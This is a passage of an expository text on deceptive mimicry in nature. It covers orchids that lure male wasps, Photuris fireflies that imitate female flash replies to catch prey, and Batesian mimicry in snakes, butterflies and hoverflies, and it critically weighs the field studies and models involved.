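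To find out whether bees could learn the flowers' patterns, the researchers trained 16 honeybees on printed copies. Eight learned to distinguish patterns from different plants, choosing correctly more than 70% of the time. The other eight could not distinguish patterns from the same plant even after 140 decisions. This is only indirect evidence about wild males, because the honeybees needed at least 50 decisions to learn the difference and a male visits only a few orchids. But Paulus also tested wild males, placing flowers behind clear plastic and blowing the same scent over each. The males too could distinguish flowers from different plants by sight, but not flowers from the same plant.

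This kind of learning can help the orchid. A male that avoids every flower on one plant is likely to take its pollen to another plant, and self-pollination in *Ophrys* produces very few seeds. Paulus adds that the orchid can also benefit if the male stays on the same plant. Because scents differ slightly between its flowers, he may try another one and remove more pollen, or deliver pollen he already carries. If he does this quickly, the delay before a fresh pollen bundle bends should limit self-pollination.

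The variation in scent also limits what a male can learn from one bad experience. If he avoided only that exact scent, he would still respond to the next flower, but avoiding everything similar might lead him to reject real females. Bees looking for food face a milder version of this problem. Aguiar, Giurfa and Sazima (2020), in *A cognitive analysis of deceptive pollination*, trained stingless bees to associate a colour with an empty artificial flower, then offered them that colour and a clearly different one, both without food. About 80% of the bees chose the new colour. With three colours in a series, bees trained to avoid one end also avoided the middle and preferred the far end. Variation therefore helps a deceptive flower only if the flower seems different enough from the one the bee has learned to avoid.

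If males avoid the flowers they have already met, rare types should have an advantage, which is the negative frequency dependence described earlier. The field evidence for this is weak. One study of a food-deceptive orchid found that its rarer colour form did better, but later studies of the same species and studies of several other orchids did not find this advantage. Stejskal and colleagues predicted an advantage for rare patterns in *O. heldreichii* but did not test it. They also point out that flowers on one plant may look alike because they share genes and develop together.

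### An arms race, or no escape?

If orchids reduce the number of offspring that males leave, selection should favour males that can tell flowers from females. That would in turn favour orchids that mimic females more closely, producing an evolutionary arms race. Wong and Schiestl interpreted the harm to female wasps as a sign of such a race, and Gaskett and colleagues suggested that wasted sperm could drive one. Other biologists doubted that orchids reduce males' reproduction enough on average to drive an arms race, since many males live where no orchids grow.

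Lehtonen and Whitehead built a mathematical model of the problem in which two traits evolve. One is how far the orchid's average signal is from the average female's, and the other is how far a signal can be from the female average before the male rejects it. Orchid and female signals are both normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. A male's success is his chance of a real mating per encounter, divided by the average time and energy he uses per encounter.

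Suppose half the signals a male meets come from orchids, and a real mating takes 1 unit of effort, an attempt with an orchid 0.9, and a rejection 0.1. The formula then gives these results for a choosy male, who accepts only signals within 1.5 standard deviations of the female average, and for a male who accepts every signal.

| Distance between orchid and female averages | Success of the choosy male | Success of the male who accepts everything |
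|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The choosy male always refuses about 13% of real females. While the orchids are poor copies, this loss is small compared with the benefit of avoiding nearly all of them. When the copies are perfect, he also refuses only about 13% of the orchids, and the effort this saves doesn't make up for the matings he misses. In the model, males therefore become choosier at first and then, as Lehtonen and Whitehead put it, "give up". Accurate orchids and undiscriminating males are the stable result over a wide range of conditions. The proportion of orchids affects how choosy males become along the way, but not the final result.

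The result depends on how much fitness the orchid loses by copying the female insect. If it loses little, the mimicry succeeds even when the deceived males lose a great deal. If both sides lose a lot, the mimicry disappears. At intermediate losses, mimicry evolves only if the plant already resembles the female closely enough. A lasting balance between imperfect mimics and fairly choosy males requires that the mimic loses a lot of fitness by copying and has no good alternative way to reproduce. Lehtonen and Whitehead expect copying a scent to reduce fitness less than copying an elaborate shape, which would help explain why so much sexual deception relies on scent.

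The model keeps the female's signal fixed, so it leaves out one way wasps could escape the deception: females could evolve a new scent and males could evolve to follow it. That change may be difficult to start, because a female with an unusual scent might attract no males at first. The reductions in fitness used in the model are also assumed rather than measured in any wasp.

The model also makes the dispute harder to settle, because insects that show no resistance today may have ancestors that resisted and later stopped. Jasim, Khudair and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication*, require evidence of change on both sides to establish coevolution, so a close match between flower and insect is not enough. There is good evidence of change in the orchids, since *Ophrys* species in different regions that share a pollinator have independently evolved the same scent.

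There is no comparable evidence that the insects have adapted to the orchids. The closest finding is that male *L. excelsa* produce smaller ejaculates where tongue orchids grow. This could be an evolved defence, but it could also be a flexible response by males that perceive many females around them. For now, the evidence fits one-sided adaptation by the orchids better than a continuing arms race.

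### Sons without fathers

Even if males cannot escape, a species that loses too many matings should eventually die out. Some biologists have proposed that bees and wasps are unusually resistant to this danger because of how their sex is determined. Under *haplodiploidy*, fertilized eggs become daughters and unfertilized eggs become sons, so a female that never mates, or mates with a male that has no sperm left, can still produce sons.

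Orchids that reduce matings would increase the share of males in the next generation. The extra males could fertilize enough females for the population to survive, and would also give the orchids more inexperienced victims. Haplodiploidy is much older than sexual deception, so it cannot have evolved as a defence against orchids.

Three findings support the proposal. About 90% of sexually deceptive orchids in one survey had haplodiploid pollinators, compared with about half of the orchids that offer food or only appear to. In simulations, haplodiploid populations withstood the deception better than otherwise identical populations in which every offspring needs a father, partly because they reached a stable surplus of males. In museum and citizen-science records, *L. excelsa* populations had a higher share of males where tongue orchids grow than elsewhere.

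Each finding has weaknesses. Many sexually deceptive orchids may have inherited their dependence on bees and wasps from common ancestors, so the species in the survey may not be independent cases. Biologists have recently found more orchids that deceive fungus gnats and beetles, which are not haplodiploid. The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not that wild populations need it. The records may be biased because orchids attract males to places where people notice them. The proposers themselves ask for proper counts of males and females in the field.

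A simpler explanation is that most males rarely meet an orchid. The proposers doubt this for tongue orchids, because about 70% of the flowers receive pollen, compared with averages of 13 to 39% for other sexually deceptive orchids in Australia. But if wasps greatly outnumber flowers, most flowers can receive pollen even though most males never visit one.

Haplodiploidy could explain only why the wasp population survives, not why males keep trying to mate with orchids. A male wasp passes on his genes only through daughters, so if he wastes his sperm on a flower, he gains nothing from the sons an unmated female produces. Selection should still favour males that avoid orchids, unless those males would also miss too many females, as Lehtonen and Whitehead argue.

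## How do predatory fireflies lure the males of other species?

A male wasp that courts an orchid loses time and sometimes sperm, but a male *Photinus* firefly that courts a *Photuris* female by mistake can lose his life. The firefly also has more chances to notice his mistake, because he usually exchanges several flashes with the female before he lands. She therefore has to keep replying convincingly as he comes closer.

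### The timed exchange

In most *Photinus* species, males search for females by flying about and repeating a simple flash pattern at regular intervals, as the entomologist James Lloyd (1969) described. Females almost never flash in flight. A female perched in low vegetation answers a male of her own species after a set delay. He turns towards her and flashes again, and they repeat the exchange until he lands nearby and walks to her.

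Each identifies the other's species by the timing of its flashes. Male patterns differ in the number, length and spacing of the flashes. The female often replies with a single flash, so much of the information is in how long she waits. She seems to time her reply from the start of his flash. In *A naturalist's long walk among shadows*, Lloyd (2018) recalls experiments in which a female *Photinus australis* replied at the same interval after the start of a flash, whether the flash was unusually long or of the normal short length.

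The *Photuris* female copies this reply. Lloyd discovered the mimicry while walking around at night looking for *Photinus* females, using a pocket torch to imitate the males' flashes. *Photuris* females answered him five times. The table lists the replies he recorded in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (Lloyd, 1965). It includes temperatures where he gave them, because fireflies flash more slowly in the cold.

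| Prey species | Flash pattern of its males | Reply of the *Photuris* female |
|---|---|---|
| *Photinus ignitus* | One quick flash | One flash after 5.5 seconds (14 °C) |
| *Photinus pyralis* | One flash | One flash after 2.2 seconds (21 °C) |
| A relative of *P. collustrans* | One flash | A one-second flash after about 1 second |
| A relative of *P. consanguineus* | Two short flashes about 2 seconds apart | One flash about 1 second after the second |
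| A relative of *P. consimilis* | Two or three flashes, 1.2 to 1.4 seconds apart | Two long flashes, beginning 5 seconds after the last (about 22 °C) |

In the first four cases, the reply resembled that of the prey's own females. The fifth is better evidence because Lloyd did not know the right reply. He had found no females of that species and had failed to attract its males with his torch. When he copied the *Photuris* female's reply, several but not all of the males came to him.

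He watched the fourth female for half an hour. She answered 12 passing males and drew all of them at least part of the way, dimming her flashes as they came near. One flew into a stream and two into the grass below her. Eight came within a metre of her before she stopped answering. She caught the twelfth and began to eat him.

### One reply or several?

Lloyd had found each of these females among the males of only one prey species, so he could not tell whether a single female could give more than one reply. In 1975 he reported that some can, and that they choose their reply based on which males are passing.

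It is less clear how accurate the replies are. In *Flash behavior of female Photuris versicolor fireflies*, Vencl, Blasko and Carlson (1994) presented females with simulated male flash patterns before and after the females mated. The females' response delays varied between individuals and corresponded poorly to those of prey species in the area. The researchers concluded that a female's flashing falls into step with any regular rhythm, a process they called entrainment, rather than matching a particular reply to each prey. Entrainment would let her answer many species without a separate rule for each.

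This may not contradict Lloyd, because the two groups may have studied different species. Lloyd later decided that the Florida fireflies he had called *Photuris versicolor* belonged to a new species, *P. harrannorum*. He also maintained that *P. versicolor* does not occur on Long Island, where Vencl's university is. He was not neutral, having quarrelled publicly with a university laboratory there, but the confusion over names does make the results hard to compare. Rough timing may also be good enough to lure males if they accept a range of delays.

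Females seem to switch from courting to hunting after they mate. In 1975 Nelson, Carlson and Copeland reported that unmated *P. versicolor* females answered almost only the flash pattern of their own males, while mated females answered only that of a prey species. Vencl and his co-authors found a similar but weaker change. Unmated females will also readily eat a *Photinus* male if given one, so the switch isn't strict.

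The hunting females can also be deceived. Males of several *Photuris* species imitate the flash patterns of the males that their own females hunt. If an artificial light answers, the *Photuris* male often switches to his own species' pattern. Lloyd proposes that males use the imitation to find hunting females, then switch patterns to induce them to mate.

### What the predator gains

Most adult fireflies do not eat, but these females get both food and a chemical defence from the males they catch. *Photinus* males contain toxic steroids called lucibufagins, which fireflies can make from cholesterol, according to *The Source of Firefly Chemical Defenses*. Thomas Eisner and colleagues showed in 1997 that *Photuris* females take these steroids from their prey and that the steroids protect the females from spiders.

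The evidence that the steroids come from prey is that females that have not eaten *Photinus* contain only minimal amounts, as González, Hare and Eisner (1999) report in *Chemical egg defense in Photuris firefly "femmes fatales"*. Females that have eaten *Photinus* also pass the protection on to their eggs. Eisner's team did find tiny amounts of lucibufagins in some laboratory-reared *Photuris* that had never had access to *Photinus*, according to Silent Sparks' *Notes 7*, a companion to a book on fireflies. Biologists therefore slightly overstate the case when they write, as they often do, that *Photuris* cannot make lucibufagins at all.

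The females probably hunt for more than the steroids. Lloyd noted that captive females will even eat a cockroach and that wild ones eat a wider range of prey than a need for lucibufagins would explain. Some of their victims are males of other *Photuris* species, which should have little of the steroid.

### How often does the lure succeed?

Most males get away. Lloyd watched one *Photuris* species hunt four kinds of firefly in the field, with capture rates of 4%, 9%, 20% and 54%. He did not explain why the rates differed so much. He also saw a female of another species answer 25 males without success before she caught one.

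The most detailed counts come from a forest in central Mexico where *Photinus palaciosi* males flash in synchrony. In *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi*, Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues (2022) first established that *Photuris lugubris* preys on this species. They put one *P. palaciosi* male in a container with one *P. lugubris* at a time. Of the 16 *P. lugubris* females, 15 attacked the male and 13 ate him. None of the ten *P. lugubris* males attacked.

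Hunting in the open was much harder. The researchers saw females interacting with *P. palaciosi* males at close range 20 times, but watched only four kills from start to finish. One female exchanged signals with six males in 21 minutes and another with five in 36 minutes, but neither caught any.

The team measured this more carefully the following year. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of hunting females, each lasting until the female left or stopped answering males. The female exchanged signals with at least one male in 83 of them. Females that exchanged signals more often drew more males to within 5 centimetres, close enough to attack (a correlation of 0.65). Females with more males flying nearby also drew more of them in (a correlation of 0.46). Only nine of the 92 observations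 (9.8%) ended in a catch.

That percentage is a share of hunting sessions, and females often attracted several males in a session, so the risk to each male that came close was even lower. But the observers probably missed some females that had caught a male early in the evening, since a female takes several hours to eat one. They also did not mark the females, so they may have counted some on more than one night.

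All nine catches came on the female's first attack of the night, while other females failed up to six times. Some females may be better hunters, but the researchers could not check this because they did not know which female was which.

Selection on the males can be strong even if the capture rate is low. If following a false reply were fatal one time in 12, as it was with the female that Lloyd watched in 1965, a male that followed ten false replies would have a 58% chance of dying. Nobody has measured how many a male follows in his lifetime. At the Mexican site there are many more *P. palaciosi* males than hunting females, so Maquitico and colleagues expect the overall effect on mortality to be small.

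### How the males escape

*P. palaciosi* males usually approach females of their own species directly. With *P. lugubris* females, they often hover less than a metre away for several minutes, exchanging signals without coming closer. Those that land tend to approach slowly. When the female moves towards a male, he often drops several centimetres, and she does not follow.

The female's behaviour seems suited to a wary victim. She often presses her lantern against a leaf, which dims it and may hide that she is much larger than a *P. palaciosi* female. She usually turns the lantern off some time before she attacks.

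If males hesitate more with the predator than with their own females, they must notice some difference. They may come anyway because real females are hard to find. Lloyd often searched for an hour or two and found one *Photinus* female or none. A male that refused every doubtful reply would miss some of these rare chances to mate, so the benefit of hovering nearby to collect more evidence can outweigh the danger.

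Maquitico and colleagues regard all this as consistent with an evolutionary arms race. They cite the life–dinner principle, which holds that selection is stronger on the prey because it risks its life while the predator risks only a meal. The principle fits a little less well here because the female also gets steroids from eating a *Photinus* male, so she loses more than a meal if he escapes.

The evidence for an arms race between these two species is still weak. The descriptions of hesitant males rest on observers' impressions rather than a measured comparison. The ranch is also the only place where anyone has found *P. palaciosi* living with *Photuris*, so the males are less likely to have evolved a defence specifically against this predator. Dropping would work against many other attackers. Researchers could use an artificial light to give slightly wrong answers to males at sites without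 *Photuris*. If those males also hesitate, their caution did not evolve at the ranch.

### Does the female's light really imitate?

Maquitico and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that luring prey with light does not by itself prove mimicry. A *Photuris* female might answer *Photinus* males with the same reply she gives males of her own species. If *Photinus* males approach a wide range of lights, this reply would be enough to attract them, and there would be little selection for a closer copy of the *Photinus* female's signal. Mimicry should evolve where males are choosy. Lloyd had suggested in 1965 that the hunting began with prey whose signals already resembled the predator's own.

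This is plausible for *P. lugubris*, because its females and those of *P. palaciosi* both answer their own males with glows. The later fieldwork counts somewhat against it. The predator's glows to *P. palaciosi* males differed from those she gave her own males, so she is not just reusing her courtship reply. The observers also never saw males of a third firefly in the forest, *Photinus extensus*, fly towards her, as they might if any glow attracted them.

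But the predator may change its signal without making it more like the prey's. To find out, researchers need to compare the predator's courting and hunting glows with the replies of *P. palaciosi* females and see whether the hunting glow is the closer match. The team had begun this comparison by 2024. Until it is finished, the best evidence for imitation in fireflies comes from Lloyd's American species, whose replies came after the right delays for particular prey.

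### Has predation changed the prey's flashes?

Lloyd thought *Photuris* predation was probably among the strongest influences on firefly signals in the Americas. The older explanation for the variety of flashes is that species living in the same place need different signals to avoid courting each other by mistake.

Stanger-Hall and Lloyd (2015), in *Flash signal evolution in Photinus fireflies*, tested both ideas on 34 of the 35 described North American *Photinus* species, accounting for how the species are related. Each idea explained a different part of the male's signal. Flash length had diverged between species that live together, as expected if they had evolved to avoid courting each other. The dark interval between flash patterns was longer in species that live alongside more species of *Photuris*.

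The second result supports an effect of predation, but the number of *Photuris* species is a crude measure of danger. Not all of them hunt fireflies, and one common hunter could matter more than several rare ones. Longer intervals may also have little to do with false replies. Lloyd and Wing (1983) reported in *Nocturnal aerial predation of fireflies by light-seeking fireflies* that *Photuris* females sometimes chase flying fireflies by their light. A male that stays dark for longer should be harder to follow. In *Bioluminescent Signals*, Stanger-Hall and Oakley (2019) suggest another explanation that doesn't require deception: fireflies probably flash intermittently because of predation, since a continuous glow gives a moving male away.

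A signal that real females answer correctly and predators get wrong would be better evidence that deception has had an effect. Lloyd found a candidate in *Photinus macdermotti*, whose males give two flashes about two seconds apart. He showed females the normal pattern once or twice and then only single flashes. The *P. macdermotti* females replied as though they had seen the missing second flash, while hunting *Photuris harrannorum* females gave a long, ragged flash after little delay. A male could therefore identify a predator by leaving out his second flash.

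Lloyd suspected that something like this had happened in the ancestry of *P. ignitus*. Its males flash once, but its females wait a long time to answer, as if still leaving time for a second flash. A related species, *P. indictus*, has no lantern, is active by day and finds mates by scent, perhaps because its ancestors escaped the predators by giving up flashing. Lloyd offered both histories as conjectures, and other causes could have produced the same signals.

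### A katydid and a spider

Other predators exploit similar exchanges. In 2009 David Marshall and Kathy Hill described an Australian katydid, *Chlorobalius leucoviridis*, that eats male cicadas. When a male cicada sings, a receptive female answers by clicking her wings at a particular point in the song. The katydid clicks at the same point, and the male comes to it.

The katydid can correctly answer the songs of many cicada species, including some it could never have met in the wild. It cannot have evolved a separate reply to each of those. Marshall and Hill proposed that it relies on features that many cicada songs share. This makes it more plausible that *Photuris* uses a general rule, although the katydid's timing is better than what Vencl and his co-authors found.

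In the other case, the predator makes no signal itself. Xinhua Fu and colleagues reported in 2024 that the orb-weaving spider *Araneus ventricosus* catches many males of the firefly *Abscondita terminalis* in its webs but few females. Free males normally flash in several pulses with two lanterns, while females flash in single pulses with one. When a spider was present, males caught in the web gave single pulses with one lantern, much like females, and more males flew into the web.

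The spider clearly benefits, but how it changes the flashes is uncertain. Its venom or repeated bites might be responsible. If any injured male would flash like this, the resemblance to a female could be an accident that the spider exploits. Other trapped fireflies also produce light. *P. palaciosi* males flash continuously when spiders have wrapped them in silk, although observers in Mexico never saw one flash while a *Photuris* female was attacking him.

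## Why do warning colours still work when harmless species copy them?

Warning colours can keep working despite much more copying than firefly signals can, because a predator that trusts a false warning loses only a meal, whereas a male firefly that trusts a false signal can die.

In 1862, Henry Walter Bates explained how harmless species come to resemble foul-tasting ones, in a paper on the insects of the Amazon valley. Predators eat fewer members of an edible species if it happens to look a little like a foul-tasting one, so selection makes the resemblance closer. Bates called such cases "a most powerful proof of the theory of natural selection" (quoted in Pfennig and Mullen, 2010, *Mimics without models*).

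Biologists can test this idea. If it is right, warning colours should protect their owners less as mimics become more common relative to their models, because more attacks on animals with those colours end in a good meal. This is negative frequency dependence again. Where the model is absent, predators have no reason to avoid its colours, and a mimic should do worse than a camouflaged animal because it is easier to see.

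### Clay snakes in the woods

Coral snakes, which are venomous relatives of cobras, have rings of red, black and yellow or white. Several harmless kingsnakes have similar rings. In 2001 David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig published a test of whether the rings protect kingsnakes only where coral snakes live.

Researchers made snake replicas from plasticine, a soft clay that keeps tooth marks, and set them out in groups of three. One had a kingsnake's rings, one had the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one was plain brown. They included the striped replica to check whether predators simply avoid bright colours. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), they used 24 sites in Arizona and 16 in the Carolinas, some inside and some outside the range of coral snakes. Karin Pfennig identified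 the attacks without knowing where each replica had been.

If predators ignored the pattern, a third of the attacks would fall on ringed replicas. Endeavors, the research magazine of the University of North Carolina, reported that the share in Arizona was about 13% where coral snakes live and about 50% where they do not. In North Carolina outside the coral snake's range, it was 65%. Scientific American's *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics* gives somewhat different figures for the Carolinas, about 50% outside the range and 6% inside. In both accounts, the rings lowered a replica's share of attacks where coral snakes live and raised it where they do not. Because these are shares of attacks at each place, they don't depend on how many predators lived there.

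Attacks on ringed replicas also rose gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, as coral snakes became rarer. This gradual rise matches Bates's prediction more closely than a comparison of places with and without coral snakes does.

The researchers thought that predators inherit their caution, since an animal killed by its first bite cannot learn from it. Other experiments show that inherited caution exists. Pfennig and Mullen describe hand-reared motmots and kiskadees, two kinds of tropical bird, that avoided rods painted with red, yellow and black rings although they had never met a coral snake. Inexperienced striated herons, even those from places without sea snakes, avoided venomous sea snakes but not harmless snakes or eels.

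Inheritance explains the differences within Arizona less convincingly. Some sites there were on the same mountain, within about three miles of each other. Coyotes and bears can easily walk that far, so predators at the top and bottom are unlikely to have evolved separately. Learning, or a different mix of predator species at each height, could explain the pattern better.

Experiments with clay snakes have other weaknesses. Goiran, Shine and Shine (2022), in *The banded colour patterns of sea snakes discourage attack by predatory fishes*, point out that a tooth mark may come from a curious animal or a scavenger, and that a predator may take a motionless replica for a dead, harmless snake. In one study, coatis, which are relatives of the raccoon, avoided rubber replicas of coral snakes but not live ones.

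A later experiment in the mountains of Honduras had the opposite result. According to *Predator-based selection and the impact of edge sympatry*, replicas with mimetic colours received significantly more attacks than camouflaged ones at the edge of the coral snakes' range. Coral snakes should be rare there and protection weak, so the result is compatible with Bates's idea. But it shows that a few coral snakes nearby are not always enough to protect a mimic.

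### Mimics without models

Many mimics live where their models don't, which is surprising if mimics do badly without their models. Pfennig and Mullen checked 12 well-known mimic-model pairs among butterflies and snakes in the United States and Canada, and in ten of them the mimic's range extended beyond the model's. The scarlet kingsnake lives up to 650 kilometres beyond the range of its model, the eastern coral snake, and about 60% of the kingsnake's range has no coral snakes.

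Some of these mimics may still get protection. Migrating birds can take their caution with them, and some predators avoid bright or unfamiliar prey in general. The colours may also have other uses. A ringed pattern can break up a snake's outline or blur when the snake moves, which would make it harder to see or follow. Some supposed mimics, such as the viceroy butterfly, turn out to be poisonous themselves.

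Other mimics probably live where their colours don't protect them. Genetic evidence suggests that scarlet kingsnakes spread beyond the coral snakes' range within the past 10,000 years. Kingsnakes inside the range still breed with those outside, which keeps bringing in genes for rings where rings are harmful. Fossils at least 11 million years old in Nebraska suggest that coral snakes once lived much further north and west.

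The kingsnakes in the Sandhills of the Carolinas are harder to explain. PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous* reports that nobody has seen a coral snake there since 1960, yet the kingsnakes have become more accurate copies since then. Predators may have kept avoiding the closest copies for decades after the danger ended. If predators inherit this caution, it could take many generations to disappear.

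### What happens when mimics become common?

Comparing places with and without a model tests only the extreme case. *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues, 2018) compared two places where model and mimic live in different proportions. The model was the butterfly *Adelpha iphiclus*, which is probably distasteful, and the mimic was *A. serpa*.

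In Ecuador, where the model is much more common than the mimic, predators attacked artificial versions of the two species equally rarely. In Costa Rica, where the species are about equally common, predators attacked the artificial mimics more readily than the models. So predators could tell the two butterflies apart, but in Ecuador they did not act on the difference, as the acceptance rule predicts when models are common. The comparison involves only two countries, though, which may also differ in their predators and other prey.

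A different test is possible in a population with both mimics and non-mimics. If mimics do better than non-mimics when rare and worse when common, the population should settle at a mixture in which both do equally well. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* describes this as a general way for deceptive mimicry to keep two or more types in one species.

The turtle-headed sea snake, which eats fish eggs and has almost no venom, may be an example. Near Noumea in New Caledonia, about 80% of these snakes are black, about 10% have bright black-and-white bands, and the rest have grey bands that darken with age. Several highly venomous sea snakes in the same bays are banded. Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, analysed 18 years of surveys, with 2,673 captures of 1,427 snakes.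 When a colour was unusually common one year, its share of the population usually fell by the next, and when it was unusually rare, its share usually rose.

Shine and colleagues took this as proof of negative frequency dependence, but chance could produce the same pattern. Even if the true proportions never changed and the yearly counts varied only because the team caught different snakes, a lower count would tend to follow an unusually high one, just as a lower roll usually follows a very high roll of the dice. The team's own test found no significant change in the proportions from year to year.

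The long-term stability isn't conclusive either. The snakes take two or three years to mature, so 18 years is only about six to nine generations, and inherited colours can stay at similar frequencies for that long without selection. The study also found no difference in survival between tagged snakes of different colours. That isn't evidence against mimicry, because the colour types should do equally well once their frequencies have stabilised, and the bands may matter mostly for newborn snakes.

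There is better evidence that the bands protect the snakes. Goiran and colleagues removed the hooks from 30-centimetre fishing lures, the size of a newborn snake, and painted each in one of three colour patterns. A snorkeller towed each lure along a 50-metre line while a second swimmer watched the fish. In ten trials with each colour, large predatory fish attacked black lures 12 times and grey-banded lures twice, but never attacked black-and-white lures.

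Fish followed or attacked lures of all three colours about equally often (40 times for black, 42 for grey-banded and 48 for black-and-white), so they had seen the banded lures. Using moving lures and watching the fish directly also removes most of the doubts about clay snakes. However, one species, the coral trout, made ten of the 14 attacks, and some trials had several attacks, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The study could not test whether the bands would protect snakes less if they were more common, because the proportion of banded snakes hardly varies in these bays.

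Even if bands deter fish, pollution may explain why black snakes are common. Dark skin binds metals and other pollutants, which the snakes get rid of when they shed it. Selection may therefore favour black skin until banded snakes are rare enough for their bands to work well.

### More mimics than models

In *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016) showed that coral snake mimics are more common than coral snakes almost everywhere, although biologists had long assumed that mimics had to be rarer than their models, or at most about equally common. They mapped the ranges of more than 1,000 snake species in the Americas and found two to six times as many mimic species as coral snake species in a given place. Mimics also outnumbered coral snakes among museum specimens in 70% of the map squares where coral snakes occur.

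The rest of the study gives strong evidence that the harmless snakes are mimics, though some biologists had used such numbers to argue otherwise. Places with many coral snake species have 50 to 100% more mimetic species than their overall number of snake species would predict. Red-and-black colouring evolved separately at least 19 times in harmless American snakes, and wherever the researchers could date its origin reliably, it came after coral snakes had arrived.

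The excess of mimics may be partly an artefact. Davis Rabosky and colleagues counted any American snake as a mimic if its colours were within the range found in coral snakes, including some that are plain red. Coral snakes are secretive, so collectors may also find fewer of them than of their mimics. But the old rule had little basis when the model is deadly, as the earlier break-even point of 1 harmful animal in 21 illustrates. Even a bitter model can protect many mimics. Davis Rabosky and colleagues cite an old experiment in which starlings kept avoiding some edible mealworms when these outnumbered bitter ones nine to one.

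The number of models in an area may also matter more than the ratio of mimics to models. In simulations by Honma and colleagues, the number of models had much more effect on the danger to both species. A predator with plenty of other food needs only an occasional bad meal to remind it to stay away. This explanation would fit the red-spotted purple, an American butterfly that mimics the poisonous pipevine swallowtail. *A Rare Model Limits the Distribution of its More Common Mimic* (Ries and Mullen, 2008) uses 29 years of field records to show that the model is rarer than its mimic but still determines where the mimic can live.

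The snake study also found that many lineages of mimics went back to camouflage, which mimicry theory had not predicted. Most did so in the tropics, where coral snakes are most diverse, so the disappearance of the models can't explain most of these losses. Nobody has found comparable losses in insects. At least a third of the mimetic snake species in the Americas vary in their red or black markings. Some losses may therefore begin in populations where the mimics have become too common and a plainer snake does just as well, though Davis Rabosky and colleagues did not test this.

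The first step from camouflage to mimicry looks even harder, because a half-formed copy is easy to see but not yet convincing. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009) established that the scarlet kingsnake's ancestors were camouflaged, then put out replicas with intermediate patterns. Where coral snakes were rare, predators attacked these replicas more than camouflaged or fully mimetic ones, but not where coral snakes were common. A common and dangerous model therefore seems to make predators cautious enough to spare even a rough copy.

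### Why are so many copies poor?

Some hoverflies, which are harmless, look almost exactly like wasps. Others have only some yellow and black, and a person can tell at a glance that they are flies. Poor mimics generally suffer more attacks than good ones, so selection should keep improving them. Biologists have several explanations for why it doesn't.

The copies may look more convincing to predators than to people. A person can take time to study a hoverfly, while a predator may see it only briefly and with different eyesight. Predators may also use only some of the features that people notice. The scarlet kingsnake has red rings next to black ones, whereas North American coral snakes have red next to yellow. Hikers learn rhymes to remember this difference, but it does not seem to make predators attack kingsnakes more.

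A second idea, known as relaxed selection, is that predators see the difference and still stay away because a mistake would be too costly. The acceptance rule shows how this works. Suppose half the animals with a warning pattern are harmful and each harmless one is worth 1 to the predator. Each species varies normally in appearance, with a standard deviation of 1. A predator that follows the best rule then leaves mimics alone this often:

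| Distance between mimic and model averages | Mimics avoided if attacking a model costs 1 | Mimics avoided if attacking a model costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 7% | 31% |
| 2 standard deviations | 16% | 69% |
| 1 standard deviation | 31% | 99% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 40% | Almost 100% |

The predator's eyesight is the same in both columns. If the model is only mildly unpleasant, a mimic at a distance of 1 still gains a good deal by resembling it more closely. If the model is dangerous, a mimic at that distance has almost nothing left to gain, and selection stops improving it. But very poor copies gain more from improving when the model is dangerous. Moving from a distance of 3 to 2 then raises avoidance by 38 percentage points, compared with 9 when the model is mildly unpleasant. Relaxed selection can therefore explain why mimics stop short of perfection more easily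 than why some remain crude.

Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested this on 30 people at a British university. Each person saw 30 patterns of blue and yellow pixels, one at a time, and chose to attack or skip each one. Each pixel had a 50% chance of being blue in the models, and a chance of anywhere from 20 to 80% in the mimics. People won a point for attacking a mimic and lost one for attacking a model. Those who attacked a model also got either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration, depending on their group.

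The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they avoided models, and together they avoided 93% of them. But the people who risked a shock also avoided poorer mimics. The mimics they spared were on average about 6 percentage points further from the models' colour mix than those the other group spared. They also took longer to attack patterns that looked like a model. Both groups had the same view of the patterns, so the difference was in what they were willing to risk.

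Evidence from other animals is weaker. An earlier experiment with great tits varied how bitter the models were, and the effect on mimics was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. A comparison of salamanders found no link between how poisonous the model was and how closely the mimic resembled it. Pike and Burman suggest that a bitter taste may be too mild a penalty to show the effect.

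Other explanations involve competing demands on the mimic. A mimic that lives among two harmful species might do best by looking a bit like both. Several kinds of predator may hunt it, some of them easily deceived. Pfennig and Kikuchi (2012) proposed that competition between species can also keep a mimic from matching its model closely. These explanations are compatible, and different mimics may be imperfect for different reasons.

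### Printed flies and wasps

These explanations are hard to compare using real mimics, because many of the most informative intermediate forms don't exist. Earlier experiments mostly used dead insects or crude substitutes such as coloured squares, according to Popular Science's *Flies disguised as wasps can’t fool birds*. For *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Christopher Taylor and colleagues (2025) created intermediate forms themselves. They made three-dimensional images of real flies and wasps, blended them by computer in any proportion, and printed the results in full colour.

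Wild great tits at first showed no preference between printed flies and printed wasps. After three weeks, 88% of their early choices were flies. The birds later learned to distinguish wasps from mimics that were 75% wasp and 25% fly. Many real hoverflies look much less like wasps than those mimics did, so the limits of birds' eyesight cannot explain why these hoverflies survive.

The researchers also varied single features. Birds were better at using differences in colour and size than in shape and pattern. A mimic with the right colours and size may therefore gain little from also having a wasp's narrow waist or exact stripe pattern. People may call such an insect a poor mimic because of features that matter little to birds.

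Printed insects intermediate between two models got no special protection from birds, which is evidence against the idea that a mimic benefits from resembling two models at once. If the same holds in the wild, an intermediate mimic is just an inaccurate copy of each model.

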